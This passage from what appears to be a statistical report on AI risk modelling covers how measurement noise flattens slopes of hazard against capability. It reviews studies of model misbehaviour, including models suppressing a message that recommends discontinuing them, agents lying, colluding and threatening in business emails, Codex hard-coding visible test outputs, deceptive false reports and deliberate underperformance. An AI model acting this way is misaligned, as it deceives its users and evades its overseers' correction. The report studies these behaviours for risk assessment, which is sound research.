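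METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how large the problem is for real models. Suppose a hazard doubles whenever the time horizon doubles, and a modeller wants to predict the hazard of GPT-6 Astra, which has a horizon of about 40 hours. A sample of models from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 centres on a horizon of about 5 hours, almost three doublings lower. With the earlier λ of 0.71 for that sample, the fitted line would understate the hazard by a factor of 1.8. If none of the error were shared between models, λ would be 0.38 and the factor would be 3.5.

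Starting the sample at GPT-4 moves its centre down to about 54 minutes, so the modeller has to extrapolate over 5.5 doublings. But λ rises to 0.96 and the understatement falls to 16%. A wide sample can therefore give a better forecast than a recent one if the relationship between capability and hazard has stayed the same. Neither correcting for noise nor widening the sample helps if the true curve bends above the range of the data.

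### Safety limits and claims about cause

Suppose a regulator will tolerate a harmful event in at most 1% of runs. In the running example, models reach that rate at a true capability of 2.30. A regulator who used the flattened curve would set the capability limit at 3.08, where the true rate is 2.2%.

If the limit applies to scores on the same noisy test, and models still come from the same population, a limit of 3.08 is correct on average. But 39% of the models with exactly that score would have a hazard rate above 1%. To be 95% sure that a model at the limit was below 1%, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 2.0. Noise in the score is therefore a reason for a stricter limit even when the flattened curve predicts well on average.

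*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers mostly express the risk they will accept as capability thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds for hacking. One OpenAI threshold is reached when a model automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One from Magic, an AI coding company, is reached when a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding previously unknown vulnerabilities at least tenfold. These thresholds describe what a model can do, whatever its score, so estimating the risk at one of them requires the slope of risk against true capability.

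A claim about how capability affects risk also needs the corrected slope. In the running example, if further training raises a model's true capability by one standard deviation and changes nothing else, its hazard rate rises 2.7-fold. The flattened slope predicts only a doubling.

Correcting for noise doesn't by itself make the slope causal. Huang and colleagues found that extended reasoning improved the capabilities of several of Alibaba's Qwen models but also strengthened their misaligned motives, so comparing the models with and without it would not isolate the effect of capability. Safety training could instead bias the slope downward if the developers of the strongest models also do the most safety training.

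### The two-step forecast

To forecast risk at a future date, a modeller can combine a trend in capability over time with a risk slope. Suppose that true capability rises by g per year and that a limited computing budget compresses the score, so that only a share b of each true difference survives. The two steps then give

(b × g) × (β / b) × λ′ = λ′gβ.

The compression cancels because it makes the trend over time too shallow and the risk slope too steep by the same factor. Random noise does not cancel because it flattens only the risk slope.

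In the earlier example of compression, a 16-fold rise in the hazard rate spanned five doublings of the time horizon at the low computing budget and eight at the high one. A modeller who uses the same budget to estimate both the capability trend and the risk slope recovers the 16-fold rise. One who combines the trend from the high budget with the slope from the low one forecasts an 84-fold rise. If noise then multiplies the risk slope by a λ′ of 0.7, even a modeller who uses one budget throughout forecasts only a 7-fold rise.

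The case for leaving the slope uncorrected doesn't apply to forecasts from a trend line. Each point on the line is an average over many models, so scores that are too high or too low by chance largely cancel. A forecast of 3 therefore means a true capability of about 3, whereas a single model's score of 3 probably overstates its capability.

Regressing log hazard on release date avoids the attenuation because the date is known exactly. The slope is then gβ plus the effect of anything else that changes over time, such as better safeguards. That slope may be enough for a forecast that assumes all these trends will continue.

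The direct regression can't predict how the hazard will change if progress speeds up. Suppose again that the hazard doubles with each doubling of the time horizon. A regression on data from a period when horizons doubled every seven months would predict a 3.3-fold rise in the hazard per year. At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the rise would be 10-fold. A two-step forecast can use the new trend without waiting for new hazard data. The direct regression also can't be used to set a limit on capability, and it predicts poorly for models behind the frontier, since developers release weak models at every date.

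Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, although they forecast benchmark scores, not hazards. Using 38 models, they repeatedly fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones. As the intermediate measure of capability, they used either PC-1, a single number that summarises results on several benchmarks, or Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers.

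| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error for frontier models (points) |
|---|---|
| Release date directly | 12.5 |
| Release date, then Elo | 9.5 |
| Release date, then PC-1 | 8.2 |
| Training compute directly | 11.9 |
| Training compute, then Elo | 19.7 |
| Training compute, then PC-1 | 10.5 |

The second step probably helped because it could use every model, whereas the direct method used only the few at the frontier. This benefit seems to have outweighed any attenuation. PC-1 and Elo had an R² of 0.74, so if they measure the same capability with independent errors, at least one of them has a λ of 0.86 or less.

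But some of the test periods lasted only two months. Capability changes little in that time, so a slope that is 14% too shallow would hardly affect the forecast. Over several years, the error from that slope could outweigh the benefit of the extra data. The results therefore support two-step forecasts in the short term but provide little evidence about uncorrected ones in the long term.

### Risk models that take benchmark scores as inputs

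Most published risk models that turn benchmark results into probabilities of harm get the curve relating capability to risk from experts, so attenuation doesn't affect it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) piloted this approach with tasks from Cybench. In the fuller methodology of Murray and colleagues, a model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, so the experts' curve relates risk to something close to true capability.

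When a modeller places a real model on this curve, noise in its score can make risk look too high. The methodology is meant to support claims that "if a model scores above X", a certain level of damage is expected. For a high-scoring model from a familiar population, entering the raw score in the experts' curve makes the same error as the corrected curve, which predicted 0.020 when the average hazard rate was 0.0095. Incomplete elicitation may offset this error by making the score too low.

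*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine attack scenarios and lets a modeller enter either a fixed capability level or a distribution reflecting uncertainty about it. In the running example, a distribution centred on the raw score of 3 would raise the predicted hazard rate further, to 0.025, because the curve bends upward. The distribution has to be centred on 2.1 to predict the correct rate.

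The study reports results for two fixed capability levels. The first represents the best models of late 2025, based on scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second represents an AI that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. This second level refers to true capability beyond the range of existing models, where a flattened slope would be most misleading.

Curves based on expert estimates can be too flat even without noise in the capability scores. One of the nine human experts gave the same estimate for every benchmark task when assessing one risk factor. The estimates for eight of the nine scenarios came from language models playing the role of experts. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the models' estimates of total risk were lower than the humans', and the gap widened as the tasks became harder. If the human estimates are closer to the truth, the curves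 for the other eight scenarios may also understate how fast risk rises with capability.

Models of other risks also need the slope in true capability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes work by Righetti (2025) that converts capability evaluations into the probability and expected damage of bioterrorism. One question in that work is how much an epidemic's probability would rise if AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, which is a causal question. In their study of hacking thresholds, Jackson and Raman propose feeding evaluation results into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to set limits on risk.

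Huang and colleagues' study comes closest to the case in which the flattened slope is the right one to use. It relates measured scores to measured failure rates, and a new model could take the same tests. The fitted line needs no correction for predicting that model's failure rate, as long as the model resembles the thirteen they tested. But they also want to estimate how close systems are to "critical boundaries", and the line would be too flat for that.

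## What published comparisons of misbehaviour and capability show

Four studies from 2026 compare misbehaviour with capability across several models, so they give a rough idea of how much measurement error could be obscuring the relationship. The largest, the AISI study by Järviniemi and colleagues, measured how the details of a situation change the odds that a model takes an unsanctioned action. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, by Li, Acquisti and colleagues, studied emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses. *SpecBench*, by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, measured reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing what the user wanted. *DECEPEVAL*, by Xu, Yu and colleagues, measured how often models deceive the people they report to.

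| Study | Models | Capability measure | Misbehaviour measure | Trend as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Järviniemi and colleagues | 23 | Quartile, mostly by METR time horizon | Effect of circumstances on the odds of unsanctioned action | None for strategic circumstances overall; goal conflict matters more |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | Rank by profit when running a business alone | Share of emails that lie, manipulate, collude or threaten | None (rank correlation −0.07) |
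| Zhao and colleagues | About 8 | MMLU score | Gap between scores on visible and hidden tests | Falls |
| Xu and colleagues | 9 | A different benchmark for each type of task | Share of tasks in which the model deceives | Falls in tool use, rises weakly in coding, unclear in long tasks |

### Sorting models by a noisy score

Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 simulated environments in which a model could act against its users' wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing it. They varied 12 features of each environment at random and collected 628,653 samples. Six features were strategic, meaning they affected whether an unsanctioned action would serve the model's goals. One of these was a conflict between the AI's goals and the humans' goals. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and explicit instructions to avoid misbehaviour.

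The study used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of an unsanctioned action. Each pair of model and environment had its own intercept, which absorbed differences in how often the models misbehaved overall. The study therefore estimates whether the effect of each feature grows or shrinks as models become more capable, rather than the risk slope β. Noise in the capability measure flattens that trend too.

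The researchers avoided comparing overall misbehaviour rates because they are hard to interpret. Models hardly ever misbehaved in the first versions of the environments, so the team modified the environments until misbehaviour appeared. Tuning the environments on a single model could have inflated that model's rate, so the team tested the changes on randomly chosen models. With the 11 environments weighted equally, the published counts give rates of about 19% for GPT-4o (lowest capability quartile), 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (second quartile) and 5% for OpenAI's o3 (highest quartile).

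The team sorted the 23 models into quartiles by METR time horizon to look for trends. METR had not tested all of them, so the team placed the rest using their release dates and the capabilities of the same developer's other models. This introduces a different kind of error from the noise in a test score.

Averaging five or six models in each quartile does not cancel the noise, because noise also affects which quartile a model falls in. Models with lucky scores tend to end up in the top quartile and models with unlucky scores in the bottom one. In the running example, where λ is 0.7, about 29% of the models in the top quartile by score are not in the top quartile by true capability.

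If a modeller could sort by true capability, the top and bottom quartiles would differ by an average of 2.54 standard deviations. Sorting by score reduces that difference to 2.13, which multiplies the difference in log hazard between the two groups by √λ, a 16% reduction. Noise also spreads the scores out, so the groups' average scores differ by 3.04. A modeller who divides the difference in log hazard by the difference in average scores gets a slope of 0.70, the same as from an ordinary regression.

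Noise in the capability scores probably had little effect on the AISI study's result, because its models cover a wide range of capability. The earlier estimates of λ were 0.86 to 0.96 for a somewhat wider range, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Sorting models on scores that reliable would shrink the difference between the top and bottom quartiles by only 2–7%.

Järviniemi and colleagues also plotted individual models, rather than groups, against a second capability measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. They again found no strong trend in how far strategic features explained behaviour. The index has different errors from METR's time horizons, so measurement error would have had to obscure the same trend in both comparisons.

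The mix of developers is a bigger problem, because a difference between developers can look like a trend in capability. Seven of the 12 models in the upper two quartiles are Claude models, compared with one of the 11 in the lower two. All three of Meta's Llama models are in the lowest quartile, and all three of Google's Gemini models are in the second.

This seems to have happened with irrelevant text, one of the two features with the most consistent trends. Adding it made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's misbehave less, while Google's hardly changed and OpenAI's gave mixed results. The researchers concluded that the effect varied by model family rather than with capability.

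The other consistent trend was a growing sensitivity to goal conflict, which came largely from one environment and a few Claude models. There, a user asks the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned behaviour. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be reasonable.

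The researchers repeated the analysis without this environment and three others in which it was debatable whether the action was unsanctioned. The effect of goal conflict became much smaller in the upper two quartiles, so removing these environments changed the trend far more than a 2–7% attenuation could.

The Claude 4.5 models also remarked most often that they might be in a test. If suspecting a test made them behave better, their measured rates of misbehaviour would be too low. Two of the three are in the top quartile for capability and the other is in the third, so risk would appear to rise less with capability than it does, and more accurate capability scores would not correct this error.

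### Correcting a correlation near zero

Li and colleagues analysed 2,583 emails from 20 simulations, each lasting one simulated year. Agents running on 13 models bought stock, set prices and wrote to one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. The pipeline flagged 12.6% of emails as misaligned, and rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%.

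The study reports two near-zero results on capability, which measure different things. The first is an odds ratio of 1.04 for the capability gap between sender and receiver. It concerns whether stronger models single out weaker ones, not how misbehaviour changes with a model's own capability. Its p-value of 0.91 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 2. If λ were 0.7, correcting for noise would raise the odds ratio only to about 1.06.

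The second result is a rank correlation of −0.07 between capability and the share of misaligned emails, across the 12 models that had also run a business alone. The minus sign may mean that more capable models sent slightly more misaligned emails, because the study's chart gives the most profitable model rank 1, but the correlation is so small that its direction hardly matters.

Spearman's correction estimates how strong the correlation could be without measurement noise. It divides the observed correlation by √(λ_W × λ_Y), where λ_W is the reliability of the capability scores and λ_Y is the reliability of the misbehaviour rates. It assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, and it is only approximate for rank correlations.

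The classifier seems to add little noise to the misbehaviour rates. When Li and colleagues repeated the classification with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, the evaluated models' rates had rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.87 with the original rates. The correlation between capability and misbehaviour changed to −0.11 and −0.05.

The number of emails matters more, because one model sent only 21 and another sent 469. If the emails were independent and the true rate were 12.6%, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points for the first model and 1.5 for the second. The models' rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points, which implies a λ_Y of about 0.94 for a model that sent 200 independent emails, roughly the average number.

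But emails from the same simulation tend to resemble one another. The published interval for the overall rate is about three times as wide as it would be if the emails were independent. If the interval for each model's rate were widened by the same factor, λ_Y would fall to about 0.5. The reliability of the profit ranking is unknown, so the table uses the same value for both measures.

| Reliability of each measure | Corrected correlation | Corrected 95% interval |
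|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.07 | −0.62 to 0.52 |
| 0.9 | −0.08 | −0.69 to 0.58 |
| 0.7 | −0.10 | −0.88 to 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.14 | −1 to 1 |

Correcting for noise would not turn a correlation of −0.07 into a substantial one, even if the measures were very noisy. But the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction, because 12 models give a very wide interval even with perfect measures. The correction widens the interval further because it divides both ends by the same number as the estimate.

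The choice of models also affects the correlation more than measurement noise does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of misaligned emails, 38.1%, but Li and colleagues had to leave it out of the correlation because it had not run a business alone. Including it could have moved the correlation by about 0.2 in either direction, depending on its profit, while correcting for a reliability of 0.7 in both measures moves it by 0.03.

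### Misbehaviour that falls with capability

SpecBench has 30 tasks in which a coding agent must build a complete program, ranging from a simple parser to the core of an operating system. The agent can see one set of tests, which check the program's features one at a time. A second, hidden set checks the same features in combination. Zhao and colleagues define the reward-hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Models with higher MMLU scores tend to have smaller gaps.

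Noise in the MMLU scores cannot explain why the trend is negative, because classical error flattens a slope without reversing it. Correcting for it would make the strongest models look even safer. A rising trend could appear as a falling one only by chance in a small sample, or because of another problem, such as errors in the capability score that are related to the hazard.

The definition of the gap offers a simpler explanation for the trend. All the models pass nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly a constant minus the hidden-test score:

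cov(gap, X) = cov(visible score, X) − cov(hidden score, X) ≈ −cov(hidden score, X).

The hidden-test score also measures programming ability, so a model that programs better will have a smaller gap even if its propensity to cheat is the same.

When Zhao and colleagues examined the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share information. Weaker models produced more failures of this kind, which helps explain the trend but reveals little about deliberate cheating.

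The clearest exploit came from OpenAI's Codex, one of the stronger agents. When asked to write a compiler, it stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software chose the table because it had a higher visible score. A slope fitted to deliberate exploits could therefore differ from one fitted to the gap between visible and hidden scores, and the two could even have opposite signs.

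The trend also comes from comparing models on a fixed set of tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. If developers give stronger models longer tasks, reward hacking could become more common in real use even though stronger models have smaller gaps on the same tasks.

### Trends that differ between tasks

Xu and colleagues separate deception from incompetence more carefully. They count a false report as deception only if the model had already seen evidence against it, such as when it claims to have downloaded a file after receiving an error message. Each of their 1,532 tasks has a neutral version and an "induced" version, which adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals.

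For each type of task, one study compared deception with scores on a related benchmark. In the induced versions, more capable models generally deceived less when using tools but slightly more when coding. In long tasks, five of the nine models deceived more than 90% of the time, which left little room for differences related to capability. Unlike random noise in the outcome, such a ceiling flattens a slope measured in percentage points.

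Classical error in the capability scores could have weakened each of these trends, but it would not give them opposite signs. Chance could produce opposite signs, since there are only nine models. The models' deception rates also suggest that there may be no single trend. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Model | Tool use, induced | Coding, induced | Long tasks, neutral | Long tasks, induced |
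|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 81% | 22% | 22% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36% | 68% | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 32% | 2% | 48% |
| Grok 4.5 | 55% | 40% | 3% | 100% |

Across all nine models, the rank correlation between induced deception in tool use and in coding is −0.13. For long tasks, the correlation between the neutral and induced versions is −0.10. With an average of about 500 tasks of each type, each model's deception rates have a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points, which is too small to explain such low correlations. No single deception rate describes each model across these settings, so the slope of deception against capability could differ between settings even if capability were measured perfectly.

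The strength of the inducement also matters. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of inducements in tool-use tasks from one to four, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest the combined inducements made the manipulation more obvious. If more capable models notice such manipulation more readily, tests that use obvious manipulation would understate their risk relative to that of weaker models. The experiment covered only one model, so it cannot test this.

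### Too few models

A correlation is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 0.41 in a sample of 23 models, 0.58 with 12, or 0.67 with 9. Extra test runs on the same models don't lower these thresholds. Even the correlation of 0.84 that Huang and colleagues found in 13 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.95.

Noise makes it harder still to detect a relationship. Suppose the true correlation between capability and misbehaviour is 0.5. If both were measured without error, a study would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of a significant result. If both measures had a reliability of 0.7, it would need about 62. With only 12 models and the same noise, a study would fail to find a significant correlation about a quarter of the time, even if the true correlation were 1.

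The effective number of models may be lower than the number tested. The AISI sample includes both Gemini 2.5 Pro and its preview version, whose average rates of unsanctioned action were 41% and 40%. Two models this similar provide little more information than one. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 also behave similarly in Xu and colleagues' results. However, Li and colleagues found that rates of misaligned email varied more within model families than between them.

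These numbers weaken the argument that attenuation explains the lack of a clear trend. Measurement error may have hidden a real relationship, but the samples could easily have been too small to detect one even without that error.

### Significant results from small samples

A statistically significant result from a small, noisy study is more likely to be an overestimate, and may even have the wrong sign. Gelman (2017) warns against inferring that, because noise flattens slopes, a slope that is significant despite the noise must really be even steeper. He calls this the fallacy of "What does not kill my statistical significance makes it stronger" in an interview about *Measurement error and the replication crisis*, an article he wrote with Eric Loken.

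Only a large estimate can pass the significance test in a small sample. The table gives approximate results for repeated studies of 12 models when the true correlation is 0.3.

| | Perfect measures | Both reliabilities 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation in all studies | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Chance of a significant result | 15% | 10% |
| Average significant positive correlation | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Significant results with the wrong sign | 1% | 5% |

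Across all the noisy studies, the average correlation is too low, as the theory of attenuation predicts. Among the studies that find a significant positive correlation, the average is 0.67, more than twice the true value. Correcting that average for noise would raise it to 0.96, more than three times the true value.

Critics dispute how much of this exaggeration comes from measurement error. Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) argues that the article's simulation confuses measurement error with sampling error, and that measurement error still tends to weaken estimates. The table supports that objection. Its significant correlations are just as exaggerated when the measures are perfect, so the exaggeration comes from the small sample and from selecting significant results. But Loken and Gelman's warning holds for anyone who sees only the significant results, because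 Spearman's correction assumes no such selection.

Selection can also happen within a single study. Even if none of the 12 features in the AISI study truly became more or less influential with capability, there would be a 46% chance that at least one trend would look significant at the 5% level, assuming the trends were independent. Järviniemi and colleagues highlighted the two most consistent trends, but further checks weakened the case that either reflected a general effect of capability. In a separate article on significance testing, Gelman (2017) recommends analysing all the results rather than only the significant ones. A risk modeller following this advice would estimate the slopes for every feature or task type together and correct them for noise whether or not they are significant.

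## Repeated measurement, regression calibration and SIMEX

To correct a slope for random noise, an analyst needs to know how large the noise is. The simplest way to find out is to score every model more than once.

### Estimating λ from repeated scores

Suppose each model takes the same evaluation twice, with scores W₁ = X + U₁ and W₂ = X + U₂. If the two errors are independent of each other and of true capability, the scores have only X in common:

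cov(W₁, W₂) = var(X).

Dividing this by the variance of a single score gives λ, so the correlation between the first and second scores across models estimates λ.

Averaging the repeated scores also reduces the noise itself. The error in an average of k scores has a variance of var(U)/k, so the reliability of the average is

kλ / (1 + (k − 1)λ).

In the running example, λ is 0.70 for one run, 0.82 for an average of two and 0.90 for an average of four. A slope fitted to four-run averages would therefore be 0.90 instead of 0.70 before any correction. Each further run adds less, and raising λ above 0.95 takes nine runs.

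An estimate of λ from a small number of models is very imprecise. Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Reflection on modern methods* that if the correction factor, 1/λ, is about 1.4, a medical study has to measure 45 people twice to estimate it to within 20%, and 181 people to estimate it to within 10%. Comparisons of AI models rarely include more than two dozen models. If twelve models each took a test twice and the estimated λ was 0.7, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.26 to 0.90.

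Running each model more times leaves less noise to correct and gives a more precise estimate of the noise that remains. The table assumes twelve models, normally distributed capability and error, and an estimated λ of 0.7 for a single run.

| Runs per model | λ of the average | 95% interval for that λ | Range of correction factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.41 to 0.95 | 1.05 to 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.97 | 1.03 to 1.3 |
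| 10 | 0.96 | 0.91 to 0.99 | 1.01 to 1.1 |

With ten runs, the modeller could skip the correction and lose little.

An evaluator with a fixed budget also has to choose between more questions and more runs per question. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using every available question before repeating any. In their example, 100 questions with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 attempts each. The advantage would be smaller when estimating a risk slope, because most of it comes from averaging over easy and hard questions, and question difficulty affects all the models' scores in largely the same way.

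An analyst studying a different sample of models should reuse the noise variance rather than λ, as long as the test and the way it is run stay the same.

### What has to change between repeats

We can use repeated scores to detect only the errors that differ between them. If a prompt suits one model on every run, it will make that model look more capable than it is, and repeating the test won't expose the error.

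Morgan and colleagues estimated the reliability of blood-pressure readings in UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people, using measurements from a second visit an average of 4.3 years later. A single diastolic reading had a reliability (λ) of 0.61. Averaging two readings from the same visit raised λ only to 0.63, whereas two readings with independent errors would have raised it to 0.76. Most of a reading's deviation from the person's usual pressure therefore lasted for the whole visit.

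Waiting longer between measurements creates the opposite problem, because the thing being measured may change. For body weight, the correction factor fell from 1.05 to 1.03 when Morgan and colleagues included only people who said their weight was about the same as a year earlier. If a developer updates an AI model without changing its name, a modeller who compares scores from before and after the update will mistake the change for noise and correct too much.

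To see what this means for the design of an evaluation, suppose the noise in the running example, which has a variance of 0.43, comes from three sources. Run-to-run variation contributes 0.20, prompts that suit some models better than others contribute 0.08, and scaffolds that do so contribute 0.15. If every model goes through the same n_p prompts and n_s scaffolds, with n runs in total, then

λ = var(X) / (var(X) + 0.08/n_p + 0.15/n_s + 0.20/n).

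The table compares three ways of using four runs per model.

| Design | Remaining noise variance | λ |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt and one scaffold, four runs | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Two prompts, each with two scaffolds | 0.165 | 0.86 |
| A new prompt and a new scaffold for each run | 0.11 | 0.90 |

If every run uses the same prompt and scaffold, even unlimited runs would not raise λ above 0.81. The modeller would also underestimate the noise and so correct the slope too little. Two such runs would correlate at 0.86, and dividing the fitted slope of 0.70 by 0.86 gives 0.81 instead of the true 1.

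The third design gives the most reliable scores but can't show which source causes the most noise. That requires a crossed design, which tests every model at least twice on every combination of prompt and scaffold. Three prompts, three scaffolds and two runs make 18 evaluations per model, or 216 for twelve models. Educational testers call the analysis of such designs generalizability theory. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that grade written responses. The analysis first estimates how much each source contributes to the noise, then projects how reliable an average over any number of prompts, models and runs would be.

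Each combination of model and scaffold needs repeated runs because noise can otherwise look like a scaffold effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 6.7 points with one scaffold and by 20 points with another. But the noise from attempting each task once was about 13 points, so the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

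Running some of the models at both a low and a high computing budget lets the modeller estimate b, the share of each true difference in capability that remains at the lower budget. Averaging the scores from the two budgets would only mix two standards of capability, because the lower budget systematically reduces scores. Averaging across scaffolds is also unnecessary if the hazard comes from a product that always uses the same scaffold. If full elicitation means using each model's best scaffold, the evaluator can choose that scaffold with one set of runs and score the model on another, so that lucky runs don't inflate the result.

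### How much scaffolds contribute

Public leaderboards contain enough data for a rough estimate. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Most of them can't be used to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, because 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold. In a subset of 35 submissions where models and scaffolds overlapped, models accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 14% and particular pairings of the two for 5%.

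If each model in a regression used a different scaffold, λ would be about 0.81. With one scaffold for all the models, the scaffold's general effect would be shared, and λ would rise to 81/(81 + 5), or 0.94. The same calculation for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Bulut estimated shares of 88%, 8% and 4%, gives 0.88 and 0.96. A modeller who uses leaderboard scores can therefore bring λ much closer to 1 by keeping to one scaffold. These shares are uncertain, though, because the subset has only ten models and ten scaffolds. The 95% interval for the models' share runs from 54% to 93%.

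*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. On nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, the reliability of comparisons between models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by less than 0.1 on any benchmark, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

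Part of the disagreement with Bulut probably comes from the choice of models. The models in Bulut's subset differed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.3 on the log-odds scale. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the same variation between pairings would reduce λ from 0.94 to 0.45. Hardy and colleagues' estimates are also imprecise. On Online-Mind2Web, their measure of how well the models' results agree between two scaffolds has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

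Reliability was much higher, between 0.935 and 0.994, when Hardy and colleagues treated each combination of model and scaffold as a separate system. A modeller who measures both capability and misbehaviour on complete products may therefore have little noise to correct. But the resulting slope describes differences between products, which may come from the scaffold as well as the model.

When measuring general capability across many kinds of task, adding benchmarks improves reliability more than adding tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with over $47,000 to run every task.

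### Regression calibration

Once a modeller has an estimate of λ, they can correct the scores instead of the slope. Regression calibration replaces each score with the expected true capability of a model with that score. If capability and error are normal and the average score is m, this is

X̂ = m + λ(W − m).

In the running example, a score of 3 becomes 2.1. The regression then uses X̂ in place of W. The calibrated scores are less spread out than the raw ones, so the fitted line is steeper. In a linear regression, its slope equals the original slope divided by λ.

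The modeller can predict true capability without observing it. *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016) describes a simple way to do this with two measurements, by regressing the second on the first. The noise in the second can't be predicted from the first, so the best prediction of the second score is also the best prediction of true capability.

Calibrated scores still contain error, since a model with a score of 3 may have a true capability of 1.5 or 2.5. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) explains that the method works because it changes the type of error. The classical error in the raw scores becomes Berkson error, with true capability scattered around the calibrated score:

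X = X̂ + e, where e is unrelated to X̂.

The covariance of the outcome with X̂ is then β var(X̂), and dividing by var(X̂) leaves β.

In *Berkson Error*, Arslan (2026) simulated 1,000 datasets in which the true slope was 0.8. With raw noisy scores, the average estimate was 0.54, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope. With predicted scores, the average estimate was 0.80, and 96% of the intervals contained the true slope.

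Correcting the scores instead of the slope allows each model to have its own λ. In the running example, a model that averages 3 over four runs gets a calibrated score of 2.7 instead of 2.1. Dividing the slope by a single λ would not account for the extra runs.

If the regression has other predictors, the calibration has to use them too. In the earlier example, release date accounted for half of the variance in capability, and adding it to the regression cut the slope from 0.70 to 0.54. Calibrating on the score alone would raise the slope only to 0.77, while calibrating on both the score and release date would recover the true slope of 1.

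*Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) treats true values as missing for everyone and calibration as filling in the average value that the available measurements imply. The method can't correct for differential error, for example when models that deliberately underperform also misbehave more.

Regression calibration is only approximate for curved relationships. In the running example it recovers the slope of 1 exactly but leaves the intercept too high by the 0.15 calculated earlier, which the modeller can subtract. With logistic regression, the calibrated slope is also biased. For common hazards and a true log-odds slope of 3, a λ of 0.7 gave a fitted slope of about 1.5, which calibration would raise only to about 2.2.

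### Filling in missing capability scores

Researchers often lack scores for some AI models and estimate them from release dates or related models, as Järviniemi and colleagues did for models that METR had not tested. If each estimate equals the true average score for models of that date or family, the estimates add only Berkson error.

Estimated averages are more likely to cause bias. Butland, Armstrong and colleagues (2013), in *Measurement error in time-series analysis*, simulated studies that assign everyone in a region the average reading of its air-pollution monitors. With five or ten monitors per region, the estimated effect on deaths had little bias. With only one monitor, the estimate was 6% to 38% too small, depending on the pollutant and whether the area was urban or rural.

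The equivalent for AI is to give an untested model the score of one other model in its family. Suppose half of the variance in capability in the running example lies between families and half within them. If every model received the single-run score of one other family member, the slope would fall from 1 to 0.35. With the average score of five other members it would be 0.73, and with the exact family average it would be 1. A modeller can correct the slope in the first two cases by first shrinking the borrowed scores toward the overall average.

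Computer predictions of pollution did worse than the averages in most of Butland and colleagues' comparisons. Attenuation ranged from 19% to 54%, although the predictions' correlations with monitor readings were between 0.61 and 0.76. For the error to be Berkson error, predictions must have the right spread as well as a good correlation. An analyst can check the spread by regressing measured capability on predicted capability for AI models that have both, and the slope should be close to 1.

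Guessing capability from release date has the same weakness as regressing on the date itself, because the slope also includes the effect of anything else that changed over time. Suppose the true slope is 1, capability rises by one unit a year, and better safeguards reduce log hazard by 0.3 a year. The slope on guessed capability would be 0.7, the same as with a λ of 0.7, even though the guesses contain no classical error.

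### SIMEX

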